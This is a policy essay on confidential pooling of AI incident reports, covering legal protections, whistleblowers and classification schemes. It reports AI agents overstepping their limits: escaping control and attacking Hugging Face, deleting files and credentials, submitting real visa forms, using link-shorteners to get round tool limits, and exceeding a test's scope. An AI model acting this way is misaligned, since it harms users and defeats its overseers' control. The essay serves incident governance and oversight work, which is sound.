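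EMA distinguishes between pseudonymised data, which someone can link to a person only with separately stored information, and anonymous data, which nobody can link to a person. Anonymous data is safer but less useful. For EudraVigilance, EMA and national regulators reviewed the standard report form field by field and told senders to leave 11 fields blank and mask 13 others, because analysts don't need this information to find signals or duplicates. Senders must still fill in certain other fields, even if these could help identify someone. The regulators agreed on this common policy only in 2025, seven years after the GDPR took effect.

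An AI pool could treat account names and locations in the same way. The wording of the request is harder to handle, because it may reveal the most about the user and engineers often need it to reproduce the failure. A developer could instead write a similar request with invented files, check that the agent still fails and share that version. This would work well for common failures. But if the agent fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs, the developer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

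### When the public asks for the records

If a government agency holds a report, people may have a legal right to request it. In 2003, the FAA protected reports from airlines' own staff programmes against public disclosure (FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003)). The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, also refuses to release details of individual reports. When someone asked about a report on a two-year-old, the agency said the patient was actually an adult but withheld the other details because they could identify the patient.

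The EU's AI Act has a rule similar to California's exemption for AI incident reports, requiring authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. But California's anonymised annual summary may still reveal which company reported an incident. If the summary describes only one death, readers could probably match that death to a news story.

Public-records laws usually would not cover a private custodian's files, but they might cover a copy sent to a government agency. Marking the copy red under the Traffic Light Protocol would not help, because FIRST, which maintains the protocol, does not intend its labels to affect those laws, according to HKCERT's *New traffic light protocol standard released after five years* (2022).

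### The case for opening the reports

In March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. The FDA expects this greater openness to reduce public-records requests. The system will replace seven databases that together received about six million reports a year (Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*).

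Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, told Al-Faruque that releasing reports before staff have checked them is dangerous because people may draw the wrong conclusions. In 2004, an anaesthetist tested the US vaccine database by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The database accepted the report, which was later taken down, according to NewsGuard's *How a well-meaning U.S. government database fuels dangerous vaccine misinformation*. An open database of AI safety reports could also receive false ones from a company's critics or competitors.

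Opening an AI pool in this way would also discourage companies from volunteering information. Accascina, the pilot and former UN official who criticised the draft SAFE exchange, therefore proposes in CircleID keeping reports confidential but making their lessons public. Many people build AI systems without belonging to any group of member companies. If they never hear the lessons, they will repeat mistakes that members already understand, and members may be harmed too.

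Accascina would allow exceptions if they are "narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited". For example, the custodian might announce that a prompt gets past several models' safeguards but withhold its wording until developers have a defence. Nobody can update the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the danger could outlast any deadline. Someone other than the developer should decide whether to extend the deadline, since a company can easily mistake damage to its reputation for a threat to public safety.

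A serious objection to keeping the reports themselves confidential is that secrecy can protect companies from the people they harm. In the invented example, D's agent was flagged for deleting files ten times as often as most of the others. If a review confirmed the problem, D's rivals might learn how to avoid it while D's customers continued to lose files. Those customers could not choose a safer product or seek compensation, because they would not know about the fault.

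The usual reply is that D would not report the problem without confidentiality, so its customers would be no better off. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. This argument is convincing for near misses and for faults that only the developer could have found. It is much weaker once somebody outside the company has been harmed, because that person has a claim to know what happened, whether or not telling them helps the pool.

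NASA's rule for accidents suggests a limit on confidentiality. An AI pool could keep a developer's name confidential when the developer reports a near miss or a failure confined to its own systems. If a failure harms someone else, the developer should have to tell that person and report to the authorities under its own name. For a continuing fault like D's, the custodian could set a deadline for a fix and warn D's customers if D misses it. Some developers would probably report less under these terms, but it would be hard to defend a pool that knew about D's fault and never warned D's customers.

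## Which legal protections would make developers report?

A custodian can hide a developer's name from its rivals, but a court may still order the developer to hand over what it wrote. A candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that these details are useful to anyone trying to prevent the next failure, but could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

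In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's admission to the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. That month, four non-profit groups also sued five developers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several incidents, including the false police tip that Anthropic had disclosed.

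A report can expose a developer or its staff in six ways, and no single law covers them all.

| Exposure | How a report to a pool could cause it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's penalty | The report admits that the company broke a rule | A waiver of the penalty |
| Lawsuit | A customer uses the report to prove what the company knew | A rule that keeps the report out of evidence |
| Loss of legal privilege | The company shares an analysis that its lawyers commissioned | A rule that sharing does not end the privilege |
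| Competition law | Rivals learn each other's plans | An exemption, and limits on what they discuss |
| Duties to investors | The report contradicts what shareholders heard | Consistent disclosure |
| Reprisal | The company fires the employee who spoke | A whistleblower law |

A pool shouldn't help a company mislead investors. A rule adopted in 2023 requires companies listed in the US to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning it would matter to a reasonable investor. A confidential report to a pool can't replace that disclosure.

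### Waiving the penalty

Pilots who report to NASA's system get a limited promise from the FAA. It will not fine them or suspend their licences if they meet all of these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

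Under this promise, the FAA waives the punishment but can still rule that the pilot broke the rules. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace on 1 May, sends NASA a report on 8 May and later hears from the FAA, which saw the flight on radar. The FAA can keep a ruling against the pilot on record. If the pilot does it again two years later, the FAA can suspend the licence even if the pilot reports promptly. A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the NASA report itself as evidence, except for accidents and crimes.

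The FAA makes a similar offer to airlines, and this offer is closer to what an AI developer would need. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it some other way, stops the violation at once and agrees on a lasting fix. The violation must also not cast doubt on whether the airline is fit to operate.

The word "inadvertent" is harder to apply to AI. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, but California alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it was testing and then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. A waiver for developers would therefore have to depend on what the company decided rather than on whether anyone intended what the model did.

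The White House's AI task force has urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Agencies can waive only their own penalties, so states and injured customers could still sue.

### Keeping a report out of court

A 1996 law allows the FAA to withhold safety information that airlines and their staff submit voluntarily, if releasing it would discourage others from submitting more. The FAA can still release information to correct a continuing danger or to help a criminal investigation. But the law covers only the FAA, so a crash victim's lawyer can ask the airline for its own copy.

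US courts have disagreed about whether pilots' safety reports to their airline are privileged. A federal court in Florida recognised a limited privilege after an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, but another federal court declined to recognise one after a Comair crash in Kentucky in 2006. Pilots and airlines could not have known in advance which view a court would take, and such an uncertain protection probably does little to encourage candid reporting.

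Congress gave hospitals firmer protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. If a hospital sends its analysis of a mistake to a patient-safety organisation listed by the federal government, the analysis becomes privileged, so nobody can subpoena it or use it in court, with narrow exceptions. One exception allows its use in a criminal case if a judge first finds in private that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

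The privilege doesn't cover the original records. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose, the family can still get the medical chart and question the nurse under oath, but they can't get the analysis of why the error happened.

Courts have ruled differently on whether the federal privilege protects documents that serve two purposes. In 2012, an Illinois appeals court let the pharmacy chain Walgreens withhold reports of medication errors from a state regulator. Kentucky's supreme court ruled in 2014 that a hospital could not claim the privilege for an incident report that state law required it to create. In 2016, it said a hospital could keep such material privileged if it used other records to meet its state duties. In 2017, Florida's supreme court held that the federal law did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of medical errors.

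An AI developer could face the same dispute if it sent one document to both a pool and the state of California. The developer would be safer writing a factual notice for the state and a separate analysis for the pool.

Companies also lose protection they already have when they share too widely. In the US, a company can usually withhold its confidential communications with its lawyers and material prepared for a lawsuit. After a hacker broke into Capital One's systems in 2019, the bank's lawyers had a security firm investigate. The bank gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020, a court ordered the bank to hand the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway.

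That ruling gives a developer's lawyers a reason not to share the most useful account of a failure with a pool. In most US courts, a developer that shows a privileged document to a regulator also loses the privilege against everyone else, unless a law says otherwise.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress dealt with several of these exposures at once for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them these protections:

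- Nobody can sue a company for sharing or receiving a cyber threat indicator in the way the Act allows.
- Competitors do not break federal antitrust law by exchanging indicators or helping each other against an attack.
- Giving an indicator to the federal government does not end any legal privilege.
- Regulators generally cannot use what the government receives to take action against a company's lawful activities.

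In return, the company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act still bans price-fixing and other collusion.

The first protection shields a company from lawsuits over sharing information, but not over its own security. If a bank tells other banks how hackers got in, its customers can still sue it for failing to keep the hackers out.

An AI developer could probably use the Act to share a prompt that gets past a model's security controls, or the method an agent used to break into a server. The Act's definitions fit poorly when an agent deletes a customer's only copy of some credentials while working in a folder it had permission to change, because no attacker was involved and the agent defeated no security control. Developers would therefore have less certain protection when they report unusual observations like this one.

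The Act is also unreliable because Congress keeps letting it run out. It expired on 1 October 2025, at the start of a government shutdown, and Congress revived it about six weeks later. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports two lapses in total, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) refers to "a handful" in two years. In September 2026, lawmakers extended the Act to 11 December. On 8 December, House members introduced a spending bill that would extend it again.

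Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The White House also wants a multi-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026).

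Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected after the Act expires. But a company deciding whether to set up a sharing programme needs to know whether the law will still be in force next year.

### What competition law allows

In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. They reasoned that technical details of a threat are very different from prices, costs and production plans, and that sharing them is unlikely to help companies collude. The statement does not mention AI, but the same reasoning would apply to sharing a test that makes an AI agent delete the wrong files. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, so developers now have less official advice on cases outside cybersecurity.

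Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition. Companies can break it just by exchanging sensitive information, such as their future prices, even at a single meeting, because each then knows what the other is likely to do. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

A case about car exhausts shows the difference between legal and illegal cooperation among competitors. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that removes pollutants from diesel exhaust. In 2021, the European Commission found that they had also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the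 cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies' work on a standard filler neck or quality standards for the liquid.

An AI pool could follow the same distinction between sharing safety information and agreeing to limit competition. When a developer reports that its agent deletes unrelated files in 3 of every 100,000 runs and supplies a test, each rival can still decide how to respond. But if several developers agree to hold back their next models until they fix the problem, customers lose the chance to buy from whichever company fixes it first. A report that mentions a planned release date falls between these two cases, so the custodian should remove the date unless others need it to protect themselves.

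An agreement between developers to delay could be illegal even if its motive were safety. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. EU law allows some restrictive agreements, but only if they bring benefits that consumers share, are indispensable to those benefits and leave real competition in place. Developers that think everyone should wait would take less legal risk by asking a government to require a delay.

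### Does protection increase reporting?

In 2001, Denmark changed its aviation law to require air traffic controllers to report certain events or face a fine. The law also kept their reports confidential and protected them from punishment for most honest mistakes. Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after, according to Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the company that runs Denmark's air traffic control service. Protection probably mattered, but the duty to report began at the same time, so the figures can't show how much each contributed to the rise.

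In 1993, the US Justice Department promised automatic immunity from prosecution to the first company that confessed to taking part in a cartel before an investigation began. Applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. Fines for cartels also grew in the 1990s, which gave companies another reason to confess.

A 2008 study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel better separated the effects of immunity and enforcement. It examined a US programme that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own environmental violations. Facilities were more likely to come forward if they had immunity, and also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Facilities were not assigned to these conditions at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

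Legal protection alone can also fail to make organisations report. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was in force throughout the period when participation in the government's threat-sharing service fell from 304 organisations to 88. NASA's confidential reporting system for railways also attracted few companies.

Immunity and inspection work together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent causes a failure that could bring a $10 million fine and a $50 million lawsuit. If the developer doesn't report it, the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out and the customer has a 5% chance of winning the lawsuit. If the developer reports it, the fine is certain and the customer's chance rises to 40%, because the report proves what the company knew.

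| Developer's choice | Expected fine | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | $1.0m | $2.5m | $3.5m |
| Report without protection | $10.0m | $20.0m | $30.0m |
| Report, fine waived | $0 | $20.0m | $20.0m |
| Report, fine waived and report barred from court | $0 | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Say nothing, but audits are likely to expose the failure | $6.0m | $20.0m | $26.0m |

Waiving the fine alone falls far short of making the report worthwhile, because the lawsuit costs more. The developer reports only if the law also keeps the report out of court. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which audits raise the regulator's chance of finding out to 60% and the customer's chance of winning to 40%. The developer would then report if the regulator waived only the fine, and the customer could still use the report in court.

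### The case for and against safe harbours

GovAI recommends that governments try out safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly. Kolt and colleagues also propose protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest that each developer pay a deposit when it joins and get it back in stages if it participates in good faith. Unlike immunity alone, a deposit would give a member something to lose if the custodian found it withholding reports.

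The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opposes broad immunity. It proposes liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", to back up a developer's other duties. If a company can escape the consequences of any failure by reporting it, it has less reason to pay for careful testing. The table shows this effect on a small scale. With full protection, the failure costs the developer $2.5 million, less than the $3.5 million it would expect to pay if it stayed silent and there were no safe harbours.

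This objection is convincing against a promise that covers everything, but weaker against the FAA's conditions, which exclude accidents and deliberate violations and deny a second waiver within five years. A developer that knowingly ran a dangerous test without monitoring would not qualify under similar rules. A trial scheme could also begin with near misses, which leave no victims to compensate.

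The other main objection is that a safe harbour deprives victims of evidence. A compromise is to protect the report but still let victims sue over the conduct, as hospitals' privilege does. US law treats air crashes similarly. Lawyers suing for damages can't use the NTSB's final report, which contains its conclusions about the cause, but they can use its investigators' factual reports.

If a customer sued over the deleted credentials, this compromise would require the developer to hand over the record of the agent's commands, its permissions and any messages in which engineers discussed the problem as part of their normal work. The customer could also question those engineers under oath, but could not get the analysis that the developer wrote for the pool.

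This works less well for AI than for a hospital, where the patient's chart is usually short enough for an expert to read. Anthropic had to search 481 million records when it looked for further break-ins. A customer who received that many records without any analysis would have little hope of finding the relevant facts. The developer could also delete its logs before anyone sued, or hide ordinary engineering documents by sending them to the pool.

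A law could deal with most of this by letting the developer keep the protection only if it notified the people who were harmed, identified the relevant records for them and preserved those records for a set period. Existing documents would not become privileged when the developer sent copies to the pool. With these conditions, the compromise seems better than either full immunity or none, though some victims would still have a weaker case than if they could use the company's own analysis.

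### Protecting the people who speak

Legal protection for a company that reports does not necessarily cover its employees. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

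The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who report to their employer or an authority, but it protects those who go public only in limited cases, such as when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. Neither law clearly protects an engineer who describes a near miss to a private pool, an outside evaluator or a colleague at a rival company.

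OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how much this gap could matter. On 9 October 2026, the company said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

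The three researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. The researchers feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

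OpenAI reportedly examined the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

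Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. Their letter also says that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. According to the letter, which cites *The New York Times*, executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

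The public evidence does not show which account of the dismissals is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and disappearing messages could mean either a leak or ordinary caution. A company is entitled to stop staff from giving away its model designs. But anyone who reports to a pool will have to discuss unpublished failures with outsiders, and after October a careful employee might decide not to risk it.

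Developers could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance which staff may report to the pool, what they must leave out and who settles doubtful cases. The 2005 patient-safety law goes further by forbidding hospitals from punishing employees who report in good faith to a patient-safety organisation. A similar rule for AI would protect engineers who used the agreed channel, but still let a developer dismiss someone who passed its designs to a rival.

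## Which common codes would make reports comparable?

Even engineers who can report safely may describe the same kind of event differently. One company might record the deleted credentials as "data loss", another as "overeager cleanup" and a third as "user error". A custodian who searched for one of these terms would find only one of the three cases. A coding scheme specifies which events people should report, which fields they fill in and which terms they use.

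### Three schemes already in use

In drug monitoring, a valid report needs an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Companies and regulators exchange reports in an electronic format called E2B(R3). Its numbered fields include the dose, the dates, the outcome and whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. Each case has a worldwide number, which helps databases recognise duplicates. The reporter's own words for the reaction go in one field and a standard code in another.

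The code comes from MedDRA, a medical dictionary with more than 80,000 terms on five levels. For example, a doctor might report "interstitial pneumonia", an inflammation of the tissue around the lungs' air sacs.

| Level | Term |
|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Interstitial pneumonia |
| Preferred term | Interstitial lung disease |
| High level term | Parenchymal lung disorders |
| High level group term | Lower respiratory tract disorders (excluding obstruction and infection) |
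| System organ class | Respiratory, thoracic and mediastinal disorders |

The coder chooses only the first term, and the dictionary determines the rest. Analysts usually count preferred terms, which group synonyms, but can move up a level to search more widely.

In aviation, EU law requires national authorities to store reports in a form compatible with ECCAIRS, the European reporting software, and ADREP, ICAO's list of fields and terms. Each report gives the aircraft, the place and the phase of flight, and assigns the event to one or more categories. The category MAC covers midair collisions, near collisions and aircraft that came closer than the rules allow, so one search finds both collisions and close calls. Since 2023, European authorities have also scored each event by how severe an accident it could have caused and how close it came to causing one, which means a near miss between two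 airliners can rank above a collision with a baggage cart.

Cybersecurity uses three separate schemes. In the earlier example of a doctored photo that can take over a phone, the CVE number would identify the flaw. A code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) would give its type, such as CWE-787 for software that writes data outside the intended area of memory. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) would rate its severity from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, the flaw would score 8.8 if an attacker could send the photo over the internet without an account and gain full control, but the victim had to open it. The score would rise to 9.8 if the attack worked without anyone opening the photo.

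Because the schemes are separate, a company can dispute a score without anyone losing track of the flaw. An AI pool could copy this separation but not the scoring, which assumes an attacker.

### When coders disagree

People can use the same dictionary differently. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* (Freppel, Benis and colleagues, 2026) examined VigiBase reports on five drugs known to damage the lungs. Coders in France and Japan chose "interstitial lung disease" in 55% to 96% of cases, while those in the US and Germany more often chose "pneumonitis". Patients and other laypeople also favoured "pneumonitis". The dictionary also changes every six months, and a new term, "immune-mediated lung disease", began to appear in reports on two cancer drugs around 2019.

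These choices matter because researchers often search for a single term. For the cancer drug nivolumab, "interstitial lung disease" makes up 36% of the relevant terms in VigiBase, and adding "pneumonitis" raises the share to 79%. MedDRA has a ready-made 83-term search for this group of diseases, but half of the 22 published studies that Freppel and colleagues could read relied on preferred terms, often just one. Only six studies checked whether a different choice of reports or terms would change the result.

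Suppose two drugs are equally harmful, but one is sold mainly in Japan and the other in the US. Each has 1,000 reports, 40 of which describe the same lung disease. Japanese coders use the term "interstitial lung disease" for 32 of these reports, while American coders use it for 12. If 1% of all reports in the database use the term, the expected count for each drug is 10. The lower limit of the Uppsala centre's measure is then 1.04 for the first drug and −0.73 for the second, so only the first counts as a signal.

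For AI incidents, researchers have run only small tests of agreement. Many use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two coders each label 90% of cases harmless, they would agree on 82% of cases even if they assigned the labels at random. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is only 0.44.

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people classified how organisations responded to AI incidents. Their agreement (κ) was 0.76 overall but only 0.17 for one category, protections against conflicts of interest. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a κ of 0.89 for engineers who used a written rulebook to sort service failures into four causes. The rulebook and the small number of categories probably helped, though it may also be easier to establish why a server failed than why an agent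 deleted a file.

The hardest part of an AI incident to code differed between tests. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders classified 150 incidents involving children and agreed more on the harm than on how the system had failed. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders classified five security incidents and disagreed most about harm. Two of the three had much less background than the third, which suggests that training would help.

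Inconsistent coding would be especially harmful in a small pool. In the first example, where six developers' models share a fault, the pool had a 58% chance of receiving at least three sightings. If coders divide the sightings at random between two equally popular terms, the chance that either term reaches three falls to 35%.

An AI model could code all the reports instead. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, a language model agreed with each of the two human coders more closely than they agreed with each other. But Freppel and colleagues warn that software trained on past coding may repeat the biases in that coding. A custodian should therefore keep the original account beside the code, as drug regulators do, so that somebody can recode old cases when the terms change. It should also not use a developer's own model to classify that developer's failures.

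### What counts as an AI incident

The US guidance of October 2026 comes closest to the definition a pool of model-behaviour reports would need. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so if an agent obeys a command that a hacker hid in a web page, the event is not primarily a control incident. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

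The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. An agent could cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine. The weak point is the word "significant", because the agencies leave a common severity score to future work and tell organisations to set their own criteria in the meantime. Each developer could therefore use a different threshold.

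The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that directly or indirectly injures people, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. Its common reporting framework has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory. The Netherlands and some other countries use the framework to share information internally, but the OECD had not turned it into a public form when *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 11 other reporting schemes.

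The 12 schemes had between 7 and 53 fields and often used incompatible categories. Longpre and colleagues therefore built FLARE-AI, an open-source system that lets someone fill in one report and send it to several developers, databases and coordinators. It accepts any flaw and has six compulsory fields. Reporters first answer three questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
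- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

In FLARE-AI, the first two answers determine which further questions appear. If the third answer is yes, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. FLARE-AI can also convert reports on security flaws into a form that fits CVE, CWE and CVSS. It is meant for coordination and does not produce the reports that regulators require.

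The legal definitions are narrower. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms it lists. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems gives unexpected behaviour as an example of a malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. But unexpected behaviour that leads to none of the listed harms would fall outside the definition. The state laws mostly limit their definitions to incidents involving death, injury or catastrophe.

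In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases and compared the criteria with existing laws. They criticise the EU and California for mostly waiting until harm is confirmed. A developer may see its model help someone design a weapon but have no way to learn what that person did next.

They also object that the laws assess events one at a time. At the peak of one episode, users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might count as moderate harm, even though the total harm was severe. By contrast, EU rules require banks to add together related computer failures that have the same cause.

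Severity scales have a similar gap. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues found that the Grok images reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale has no rule for combining the category ratings.

### Reporting a change in the rate

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Filing a separate report on each of them would not be useful. Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, in which a developer reports an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way.

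Suppose an agent normally deletes files without being asked in 3 of every 100,000 runs, and customers run it a million times a month. The developer would expect about 30 cases a month. If it had to report any month with more than 45, chance alone would trigger a report about once in 250 months. If the rate doubled, there would be a 97% chance of crossing the threshold in the first month.

But 30 customers a month could lose files without triggering a report, because the method treats the usual rate as tolerable. The developer would also need a new baseline whenever it replaced the model. And the method can't detect what developers don't record. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* notes that some state-run influence campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems. Tolerances would therefore work best alongside reports of individual events.

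Developers would also have to count the same things. OpenAI's category of users with mental-health risk factors only partly overlaps with what Anthropic calls "disempowerment potential", so nobody can add the two companies' figures together.

### Coding the visa applications

How to classify Anthropic's false visa applications depends on the definition used. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, according to Hoefer. The department processed none of the 20 applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

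| Scheme | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US control incident | Probably | Nobody told the model to use the real site, but "significant" is open to interpretation |
| US near miss | Probably, if the event was not significant enough to be an incident | A more serious submission was foreseeable |
| OECD incident | Probably not | No known harm |
| OECD hazard | Probably | False applications could plausibly harm a real applicant |
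| EU serious incident | Probably not | None of the listed harms occurred |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | No death, injury or catastrophe, and no sign that the model deceived Anthropic to escape its controls |
| FLARE-AI | Yes | It accepts any flaw |
| CVE | No | Nobody identified a software weakness that an attacker could exploit |
| Tolerance-based monitoring | Possibly | The rise from 1 in May to 19 in August could cross a threshold, depending on the number of tests |

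Hoefer thinks the case looks much like a control incident. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". Both descriptions seem fair, but a developer could use the second to argue that the event was too insignificant to pool. Counting any action outside the assigned task, and recording its severity separately, would prevent developers from leaving out events for that reason.

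Even people who agree to report the case could code it differently. In FLARE-AI, a reporter who thinks someone could use agents to flood a visa office with false forms would answer yes to the second question and produce a vulnerability report, while a reporter who doesn't would answer no and produce a hazard report. Coders could also disagree about whether the cause was the model, the practice page that failed to load or the open internet connection. Microsoft warns that an investigation of an AI failure may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect, so coders should be able to list several causes in a report.

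It is also unclear whether this was one incident or 20. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists how to treat repeated failures as an open question. A pool could follow cybersecurity, where a flaw has one CVE number no matter how many computers attackers break into. The visa case would then count as one fault with 20 events.

Without common terms, developers make up their own. Anthropic sorted its October cases into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. An engineer at OpenAI would have no reason to choose the same four.

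### What an AI report should contain

An AI report needs several details that drug, aviation and software reports either lack or handle differently.

| Field | What it would show in the visa case |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether the May and August submissions came from the same model |
| Surrounding software and permissions | Whether the agent needed approval before submitting a form |
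| Instructions | Whether anyone had told it to stay on the practice page |
| Test or real use | That this was a test, and whether the model knew |
| Repeat trials | How often it submits the real form when engineers run the task again |
| Denominator | How many similar tasks it completed without doing so |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version and whether the user reached it through a website, another company's product or a direct connection. Most existing forms either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

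The sample report that accompanies FLARE-AI shows that details can still be wrong or vague. A researcher describes extracting part of the internal structure of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but the field for the affected system names only GPT-3.5-Turbo. A reader would notice the mismatch, but software that counts reports by model would count this one only under GPT-3.5-Turbo. The report also gives the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon", which could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000.

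Drug reports have a field for whether a reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. The AI equivalent is a record of repeat trials. Doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a harmful drug again, but a developer can run an agent hundreds of times in a sealed copy of the website. The report should give the number of trials even if the failure never recurred.

The denominator needs the most care. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the UK institute's test in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. In Anthropic's first search of its records, 6 of 141,006 runs, or 0.004%, contained a break-in.

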